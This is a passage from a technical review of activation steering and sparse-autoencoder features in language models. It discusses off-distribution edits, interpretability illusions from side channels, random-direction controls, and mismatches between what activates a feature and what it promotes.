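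To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the output probabilities of the unsteered model. At each step they measured the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on that curve, then added up the distances over the whole path. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve | Ratio |
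|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

On average, steering along the curve produced outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. Some of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the averages of natural activations for the intermediate days. A second experiment avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

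Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect with quantities that the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the right mean and spread. The activations for different means again formed a curve. The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700, aiming for a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation of 100. Steering along a straight line brought the mean of the predictions to 500 but made them far too spread out. Steering along the curve shifted the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

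The model can also produce a wide spread without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight-line push therefore changed a second quantity that the experimenters had meant to leave alone, but it did not necessarily put the model in a state that text could never produce. Sarfati and colleagues note that their results are limited to numerical settings.

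Neither study tested sparse features, but steering with one also follows a straight line, so the same problem could arise for a feature that responds to one stretch of a curve. A feature for "Wednesday" might point roughly along the loop near Wednesday, but a strong enough push in that direction would move the activation off the loop instead of along it to Thursday.

### Why strong steering degrades text

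Strong steering tends to make text repetitive or incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a loss of validity, their term for how reliably the later layers can process an activation. They assume that natural activations lie close to a low-dimensional set, and that validity falls as an activation moves away from that set.

Steering can affect both preference and utility. Suppose the prompt asks for a restaurant review, and consider one favourable and one unfavourable review. Preference is the log of the ratio of the favourable review's probability to the unfavourable one's. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either of these reviews rather than anything else. Steering towards praise raises preference, while steering that makes the model write gibberish lowers utility because both reviews become less likely.

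In their account, validity depends on the steering strength m through

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the natural set, and L and p determine how quickly validity falls off. Positive and negative pushes have their own values of all three. The two effects are then

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D(m) + b′

Steering raises preference directly through the term αm, but it affects utility only through the loss of validity. With m₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, α = 1 and the offsets at zero, a push of 5 gives a validity of 0.8 and a preference of 4. A push of 10 lowers validity to 0.5 but raises preference to 5. A push of 30 lowers validity to 0.1 and preference to 3, so it is both less persuasive and less coherent than a push of 10.

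Xu and colleagues tested these formulas on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using difference-of-means vectors, vectors trained for the purpose, and small changes to the model's weights. Preference rose in a nearly straight line for small pushes, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined on both sides. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves in most cases.

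This account describes the pattern well, but a close fit does not establish the cause. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, counting both directions of steering, and the curves are smooth. The account also leaves the natural set unspecified and uses the curves it is supposed to explain to estimate the distance. Normalisation alone would produce much the same shapes. In the example at the start of this section, the unrelated content keeps a share of 100/√(100² + a²), which equals (1 + a²/10,000)^(−1/2). That is exactly the validity formula with m₀ = 0, L = 10,000 and p = ½. The feature's share rises almost linearly and then levels off, as preference does. A model could therefore lose coherence because steering reduces the context's share of the normalised activation, whatever shape the set of natural activations has.

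Later layers may also undo part of the displacement. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) compares how much natural activations and artificial ones, such as random vectors of the same length, grow in length as they pass through the following layers. Natural activations sit at local peaks of this growth, unlike artificial ones. In a Llama model, the artificial activations gradually approached the natural rate of growth, which suggests that later layers move them towards more natural regions. If steered activations behave in the same way, their distance from the natural range at the edited layer overstates how unusual the rest of the computation is. However, the comparison did not include activations displaced along a sparse feature.

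### When being off-distribution matters

Interpretability experiments commonly push activations outside their natural range, and not only when steering. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that difference-of-means edits, learned swaps between runs and even plain SAE reconstructions all shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Swaps can do this even when every swapped value is natural. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. The paper also mentions published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

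Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it makes no difference to later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that stay inactive on natural input. Suppose later layers respond only to whether a component is positive or negative. Pushing it to 300 then has the same effect as a natural value of 10, so the experiment gives the right answer despite the extreme value. They stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. The size of the push doesn't matter if the claim is only that an experimenter can make the model talk about a bridge. But a result at ten times the feature's natural maximum can support the claim that a natural rise has the same effect only if the model responds similarly across that whole range.

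We cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift by distance alone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts but could become active when an intervention disturbed the model. By switching the pathways off, they could determine exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. The interventions included difference-of-means edits at up to five times their natural size, but none used sparse features.

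Liu and Chen then tested whether the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour could identify successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and no higher than 0.62 on a task about verb agreement. On the pronoun task, the successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen also looked for the same problem in the original models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure on the verb task was about 30% for one type of learned edit, which they had deliberately barred from using the directions that carry the real signal.

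Steering far outside the normal range therefore doesn't settle whether the model normally uses a direction. A model may use a feature at an activation of 10 and also respond to it at 300, but the response at 300 is not evidence for or against that use. Steering at several strengths, starting inside the natural range, is more informative than a single strong push. If the output already shifts as expected at 10, extreme activations can't explain that part of the effect. For the function vectors in Qwen and Llama, the effect within the natural range was less than 2% of the reference gain.

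## Can a direction steer the model without being one it normally uses?

A steering experiment can mislead even when the edit is no larger than the differences between ordinary runs, because the edit may reach the output through a side channel, a route that the direction's natural variation doesn't take. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens.

### A three-neuron network

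Makelov and colleagues describe a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. It computes three neurons, then adds them up with fixed weights:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The model computes its output through neuron 3. Neuron 1 tracks the input but isn't connected to the output, and neuron 2 is strongly connected to the output but stays at 0 on every input.

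Take a run with input 1 and patch in values from a run with input 5. Along a direction v of length 1, patching replaces only the activation's component along v:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). The component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum of the first two neurons, rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2. The activation therefore changes by (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) and becomes (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

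| Patched part | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the sum of two idle neurons, 1 and 2, controls the output as precisely as patching neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input, and neuron 2 affects the output. The patch uses the change in neuron 1 to set neuron 2, which doesn't happen in an ordinary run. When the input rises from 1 to 5, neuron 1 rises with it and neuron 2 stays at 0.

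Swapping values between runs usually tests natural use better than steering does, but here it gives a false positive. The component along v varies naturally, and the network reaches the swapped value on some inputs, but no input produces the combination (3, 2, 1).

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model's task was to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had worked out how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on the order of the names, and heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the right name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes very little to the task.

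The researchers searched this MLP's 3,072 neurons with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They patched from texts with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the right name's score (logit) minus the wrong name's. Without intervention, this difference averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name.

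| Patched part | Cut in the score difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Cutting the average score difference by 46.7% would lower the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Yet copying in the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, made the model slightly more confident of the right name. This happens for the same reason as in the three-neuron network. The MLP turns its 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the rest of the model. Part of the learned direction lies in those dimensions. That part does nothing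 by itself, but without it most of the direction's effect disappears.

The researchers found a stronger version of the pattern in the larger GPT2-XL. Patching along a learned direction changed which city the model named for a landmark, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP.

None of these directions was a sparse feature, and there are reasons to expect this problem to be less common with sparse features. Many SAEs, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, read the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore. SAE training also doesn't select directions for their effect on the output. In the three-neuron network, all natural activations lie along (1, 0, 1), so an SAE that reconstructs them would learn that direction, and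 steering with it would move neuron 3. This protection is weaker if researchers search a dictionary of millions of features for those that steer best, because they are then selecting for an effect on the output.

### An illusion or a fact about geometry?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such effects as real facts about how networks represent information.

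They first test neuron 3's direction by removing its disconnected part. The three-neuron network's output responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1). The part of neuron 3's direction along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. Neuron 3's direction, which is the genuine one, therefore keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40%.

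Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, so the shortened vectors must be rescaled. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues suggest it would increase it. Both shortened vectors lie on the same line, so both produce the full effect once rescaled. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions remain after the removal.

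Wu and colleagues also argue that a disconnected part is not a defect, because natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore. A representation that involves many neurons will usually include some of this variation. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that, if the hidden layer of their small network is described in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction takes the role of neuron 3. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

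The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues count flipped answers and treat a flip rate of 4.2% as finding nothing. They point out that if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, a drop to 0.5025 removes about half of the score difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

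The measurements themselves are largely undisputed. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP.

The dispute is about whether effects that always cancel are part of a model's computation. In the three-neuron network, patching along the sum of neurons 1 and 2 adds 4 to the output, patching along their difference subtracts 4, and patching both neurons changes nothing. One can say that these neurons carry two opposite signals or none. The MLP in GPT-2 can be described in either way too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if the learned direction contributes 46.7% and the whole MLP −8%, the rest of the MLP must contribute about −55%.

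Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel so exactly. They also expect to find such a direction in any MLP that lies between two components passing a signal through the residual stream. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. If such a direction exists regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding one isn't evidence of what it has learned. Successful patching along a trained direction in an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction, though not every direction with a disconnected part is misleading.

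### Hidden pathways in ordinary steering

Difference-of-means vectors can also take side channels. Grant and colleagues construct an example with an activation of four numbers and three later units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. There are two inputs of each type, and subtracting the average B activation from the average A activation gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

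| Input | Activation | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to "A" on both B inputs. On the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. On the second, it activates unit 1, which also responds to a natural A input. The steering vector had its ordinary length in both cases, and a researcher who looked only at the answers would count two equal successes.

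Grant and colleagues call this a pernicious shift. In the three-neuron network, patching along the misleading direction moves neuron 1 from 1 to 3, a harmless shift, and neuron 2 from 0 to 2, a pernicious one.

A side channel can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a context signal and a third possible answer, "C". When the signal is low, the steered network answers "A" as intended. Once the signal passes 0.75, the steered network switches to "C", which the unsteered network never does at that level. Testing a steering vector on one kind of prompt therefore cannot rule out unrelated effects on another kind.

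It is less clear how often this happens in real language models. When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, distributed alignment search readily found them. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successful patches depended mainly on planted pathways that showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A genuine route was therefore available, but training without the penalty usually found the planted one.

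The finding that successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models almost never relied on such pathways is reassuring, but it depends on what the check could detect. The check confines later MLP neurons to their natural ranges and measures how much of the effect disappears. It detected 80–94% of the successes that used the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

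### Raising words directly

A steering vector can affect the output even if no later layer responds to it. The model has one output direction u for each token in its vocabulary, and scores a token by how far the final residual stream extends along u. Since layers add to the stream, a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through is still there at the end unless later layers cancel it. With steering strength α and decoder direction d, its direct contribution to the token's score is

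α (d·u) / s

where s is the factor by which the final normalisation shrinks the stream.

Suppose d nearly coincides with the output directions of "bridge" and a few related words, so that d·u = 0.6, and let s = 10. At a natural activation of 5, the feature adds 0.3 to the score of "bridge" and multiplies its odds by about 1.35. Clamping the feature to 50 adds 3 and multiplies the odds by about 20 (ignoring the change in s). The model will produce text about bridges whether or not any later layer uses the feature as information about bridges.

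A steered model can reply fluently even if it does not normally use the direction. Once "bridge" appears in the reply, the model processes it like any other text and can continue sensibly, perhaps by mentioning a toll. A change in an answer that involves none of the words the vector directly promotes would be better evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

The model sometimes uses this route on ordinary text too. When the feature is active there, it adds the same vector to the residual stream and makes the same words more likely. If a feature becomes active just before the word "bridge" and makes that word more likely, the model does use the feature, but only to choose the next word. It would be wrong to conclude that the model uses it to represent a bridge when reasoning about one.

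The direct route can also combine with a hidden pathway. Some of the neurons that Liu and Chen planted write directly along the difference between the two answers' output directions. An intervention that exceeds these neurons' threshold by one natural standard deviation changes the score difference by about 3, nearly as much as GPT-2's usual preference for the right name in the earlier task.

### Redirecting attention

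Steering can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that it copies different information from the prompt, even if the steering vector doesn't contain that information. In the name task, the patch in GPT-2's MLP did this by changing the MLP's output along the direction that the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive to. The heads then attended more to the wrong name and copied it from the prompt, although the patch contained neither name.

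A push can change which tokens the steered token attends to, or it can make later tokens attend more to the steered token. Either effect grows quickly with the size of the push. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens. Adding 0.3 to one token's attention score raises its share from 50% to 57%, while adding 3 raises it to 95%. The head then passes on almost nothing from the other token, which may never happen on ordinary input.

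Tanyel and Ayvaz measure how much of an intervention's effect goes through attention by repeating the intervention with the attention patterns in all later layers frozen. The part of the effect that disappears must have gone through attention. At most sites inside the network, directions that they trained to change the output had larger effects than patching in the whole state, mostly because of attention. At some of these sites, patching in the whole state had no significant effect.

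As with the direct route, this is a side channel only if natural variation in the feature doesn't redirect attention in the same way. Some features may normally help determine which parts of the prompt the model attends to. Labeling such a feature by the topic of the steered output would still be wrong, because the topic came from somewhere else in the prompt.

### Would another direction have worked as well?

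Repeating the experiment with random directions is a simpler check than tracing every route to the output. The random vectors should be as long as the steering vector, because longer vectors tend to have larger effects in any direction. Several are necessary, because a single one may be unusually weak. If the steering vector were no better than random, it would outperform every one of 19 random vectors only one time in 20.

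The choice of random vectors also matters, because natural activations barely vary along most uniformly drawn directions. The difference between the activations of two unrelated texts is a stricter baseline, and a vector for an unrelated concept may be stricter still, as it was in the function-vector tests on Qwen.

If a direction steers the model better than random vectors do, that shows the direction matters, but not that the model naturally uses it. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network would also pass this test, because patching along it changes the output by 4, compared with an average of 4/3 for a random direction.

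### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a random control to whole SAEs. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They compared the two kinds on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing the others. For example, an edit might transfer some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edits change the intended fact and how well they preserve the others.

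| SAE | Random part | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions stay near random starting points | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder weights | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen version matched or beat the trained SAE, but its directions were far from random. Korznikov and colleagues let each one turn up to 37° from its starting point, keeping the cosine between them at 0.8 or above. A turn of 37° can give a direction a cosine of 0.6 with one it was originally orthogonal to, almost 30 times the typical overlap between random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. This left considerable room for training to find useful directions.

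The frozen decoder is a fairer test of random directions, but its raw scores overstate its success. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but preserve everything else. The frozen decoder scored 0.07–0.12 above that baseline and the trained SAE scored 0.22–0.24 above it, so random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement.

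Even random directions helped, partly because RAVEL tests combinations of features. It trains a mask that selects which feature activations to transfer, and with 73,728 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, a suitable combination can approximate almost any change. A good score is therefore weak evidence that any single feature corresponds to something the model uses, and most steering experiments rely on a single feature.

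Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with the same number of features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, although all explained about 71% of the variance. The researchers present their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. These results mean that neither good reconstruction nor a successful steering edit shows that a decoder direction matches one in the model.

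### Can behaviour single out one direction?

In the three-neuron network, patching along neuron 3, along the misleading direction or along (0, 2, 1) gives exactly the same output, so output alone may fail to identify a direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this ambiguity is general, and they tested it on difference-of-means vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment.

One experiment compared each vector with the direction along which the same prompts' activations varied most. The two pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with them gave similar trait scores; the averages differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The most extreme cosine, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama. Two vectors that point in roughly opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite ways, so similar scores would be surprising if both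 steered well. A simpler explanation is that neither had much effect on sentiment in this test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried to estimate how much of the activation space later layers ignore. In Llama, the activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and the two researchers treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But a direction along which activations never vary may still have a strong effect on the output, as neuron 2 shows. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

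In the paper's own measurements, adding a random vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector moved the model's next-token scores by 54–105% of the distance that steering itself had moved them. The added vectors clearly affected the output, even though similar additions barely changed the trait scores. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the theory. Many vectors can achieve the same score on one trait, but they may still differ in their other effects.

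### Models respond more strongly to some directions

Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to pushes of equal length in different directions. Because concept directions overlap slightly, a model might suppress small pushes in arbitrary directions but respond sooner to a push along a direction it uses. If models responded to all pushes of equal length alike, we could learn almost nothing about them from successful steering.

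In preliminary experiments, researchers tested this idea on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They gradually rotated the last token's activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, then measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. The rotation took place at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen. They compared three kinds of direction:

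- difference-of-means vectors for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, each built from 30 prompts per side
- the decoder directions of ten sparse features that were strongly active on the prompt
- differences between the activations of random web texts

In every model and for every concept tested, the difference-of-means vectors produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the random directions. The pattern held when the researchers let the activation's length change, measured the effect on the output probabilities instead, or made the edit at layer 8 of Gemma. The response also matched a visible change in behaviour. Steering Qwen from English to Mandarin worked best at about 20°, where about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. That rotation moves the activation by about 35% of its length.

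This result is evidence against the idea that steering directions are interchangeable, but it does not favour sparse features. In most cases, the model's responses to steering with sparse features looked like its responses to random directions. Choosing the features at random, or choosing ones that were active on the opposite kind of text, made little difference.

A strong response doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction, because a dormant direction can also have a large effect. The case is better for the difference-of-means vectors, which follow a difference that occurs between ordinary texts. However, English and Mandarin prompts differ in many ways, so one vector may combine several directions that the model uses separately. The weak response to sparse features is also ambiguous, because the experiment measured the total change near the end of the model. A feature with a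 narrow function might alter only a few words and so produce a small total change even if the model relies on it.

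## Does a feature's steering effect match what activates it?

Researchers usually label a sparse feature from the texts that activate it, but steering shows which words the feature makes the model produce, and the two can differ. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature would describe only half of what it does. Nothing in SAE training makes a feature's effect on output match the texts that activate it, so we have to measure how often they match.

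### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each half a score. Both scores rely on the logit lens, a technique that treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final residual stream and reads off the tokens it favours. For a feature with decoder direction d, the logit lens gives every token in the vocabulary the value

ℓ(d) = W_Uᵀ LN(d)

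where LN is the model's final normalisation and W_U contains one output direction per token. The 20 tokens with the highest values form the feature's list L.

For the input score, the researchers take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where it peaks. These tokens form T, and the score is the share of them that appear on the list:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

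For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature there. They then find t*, the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next token, and compute

P = (1 − r(t*)/|V|) · p(t*)

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 reduces P by only 0.4%. The score is therefore close to the probability of t* itself, because few listed tokens are likely to follow "In my experience," without steering. A score of 0.8 means that a strong push gives one listed token a probability of about 80%.

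The output score measures how well a feature controls the output when steered strongly, not what the feature contributes when the model activates it on its own. Both scores also depend on the same list of what the decoder direction would promote if no later layer changed it, so a feature that works mainly through later layers can score low on both.

### Early and late features

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Individual features rarely scored high on both. This fits the idea that early layers mainly identify what the text contains and late layers mainly determine the next word.

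The output score also predicted which features would steer well. The researchers had the model continue 50 short openings, such as "She saw a", by up to 20 tokens and counted the listed tokens in each continuation, a measure they call generation success. They chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against fluency. The count averaged about 0.5–0.6 per text across all features and 1.1–1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Depth doesn't fully explain the improvement, because filtering by output score also raised the average among late-layer features, from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4.

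This agreement is partly built in, because generation success counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. But filtering also improved results on a rerun of a steering benchmark where a separate language model judged the texts.

### "Primary" and "hair"

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is most active on words like "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. With weak steering, the model continued "She saw a" with a description of a woman dressed in black. With medium steering it wrote about a teacher, which the researchers counted as no steering effect, and with strong steering it mostly repeated "school school school".

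The top words listed for one feature in layer 22 are "hair" and its variants. The feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best steering strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Stronger steering made it repeat "hair".

The hair feature steers better, but the primary feature's effect arguably fits its label just as well. Arad and colleagues note that the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" often follows that word. If later layers use the feature as a sign that the current word is "primary", we would expect this effect. The output score doesn't capture it because "school" is not among the tokens that the decoder direction itself promotes.

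The hair feature's input score of 0 means only that the feature doesn't peak on any of the 20 listed tokens. Its activation could still follow a pattern, such as peaking on a word like "blonde" when the model is about to write "hair". In that case, a researcher who labelled the feature from the words where it peaks could mislabel it, even though the model uses it in ordinary runs to choose the next word.

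The few features with high scores on both measures often behave like the primary feature. Steering with one whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses", and steering with one for "long" produced "term". Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores generally promote words that often accompany their top token, and suggest that this makes them less suitable for steering. Such effects are more interesting than plain repetition for the question of natural use, because the model seems to treat the feature as information about the text and continue accordingly.

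### How often the meanings match

Liu and colleagues directly compared what activates a feature with what it promotes, using 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. They built an AI agent that describes both, then tests and revises its descriptions. An input description passed if at least 80% of new prompts that fitted it activated the feature and at least 80% of near misses did not. To test the output description, the agent strengthened the feature in texts where it was already active and recorded which tokens became more or less likely. This method is closer to how the model normally uses the feature than steering on a neutral prompt is.

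Both descriptions passed for 215 features. The researchers then classified how the two were related, with help from a language model.

| Relation | Share of features | Example: active on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related meanings | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

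The meanings therefore differed for 70.7% of the features, but steering would contradict a label less often than that. An experimenter who turned up the tourism feature and got a text about Malibu would reasonably count that as a success. The first two rows are also hard to separate, since mortar is related to construction materials much as Malibu is to tourism. Other related pairs would be more misleading. One feature is active on "alone" but promotes words like "horrible" and "cruel", so the steering results by themselves would suggest a label about cruelty or disgust.

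*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares feature labels written from activating texts with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. The first kind better predicted what activates a feature, and the second better predicted the feature's effect on the model's output, often by a large margin (up to 15–30%). Labels that combined both sources did better on both tests than labels from either source alone.

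When a feature's steering effect matches its label, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the match is evidence for the label. This evidence is strongest when the effect is specific and the experimenters report every feature they tried, because a search through thousands of features will turn up some matches by chance.

Better labels may also make agreement more common, since some apparent mismatches between label and effect may come from poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features in Gemma-2-9B with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. A label written only from a feature's strongest activations might fail this test, because the feature may also be weakly active on unrelated texts. When they steered with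 the matched features, they found them "surprisingly causal" of their labels, even when they used only the interpretability-based parts of their selection method.

### Effects that the label did not predict

Steering with a feature can have other effects besides the expected one. A few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic researchers tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports results for steering strengths between −20 and 20, in the study's own units. The model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed largely intact for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

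Within the range, many effects fitted the labels. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though texts about age bias do not necessarily activate it. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output.

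The labels could still be right despite these side effects. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in the texts that models learn from, so a feature that represents an anti-abortion speaker might also affect a model's answers about immigration. In preliminary tests, Anthropic's researchers found that prompting had side effects comparable to those of steering, which fits this explanation. The weak effect of the immigration feature is harder to reconcile with its label, although the measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question.

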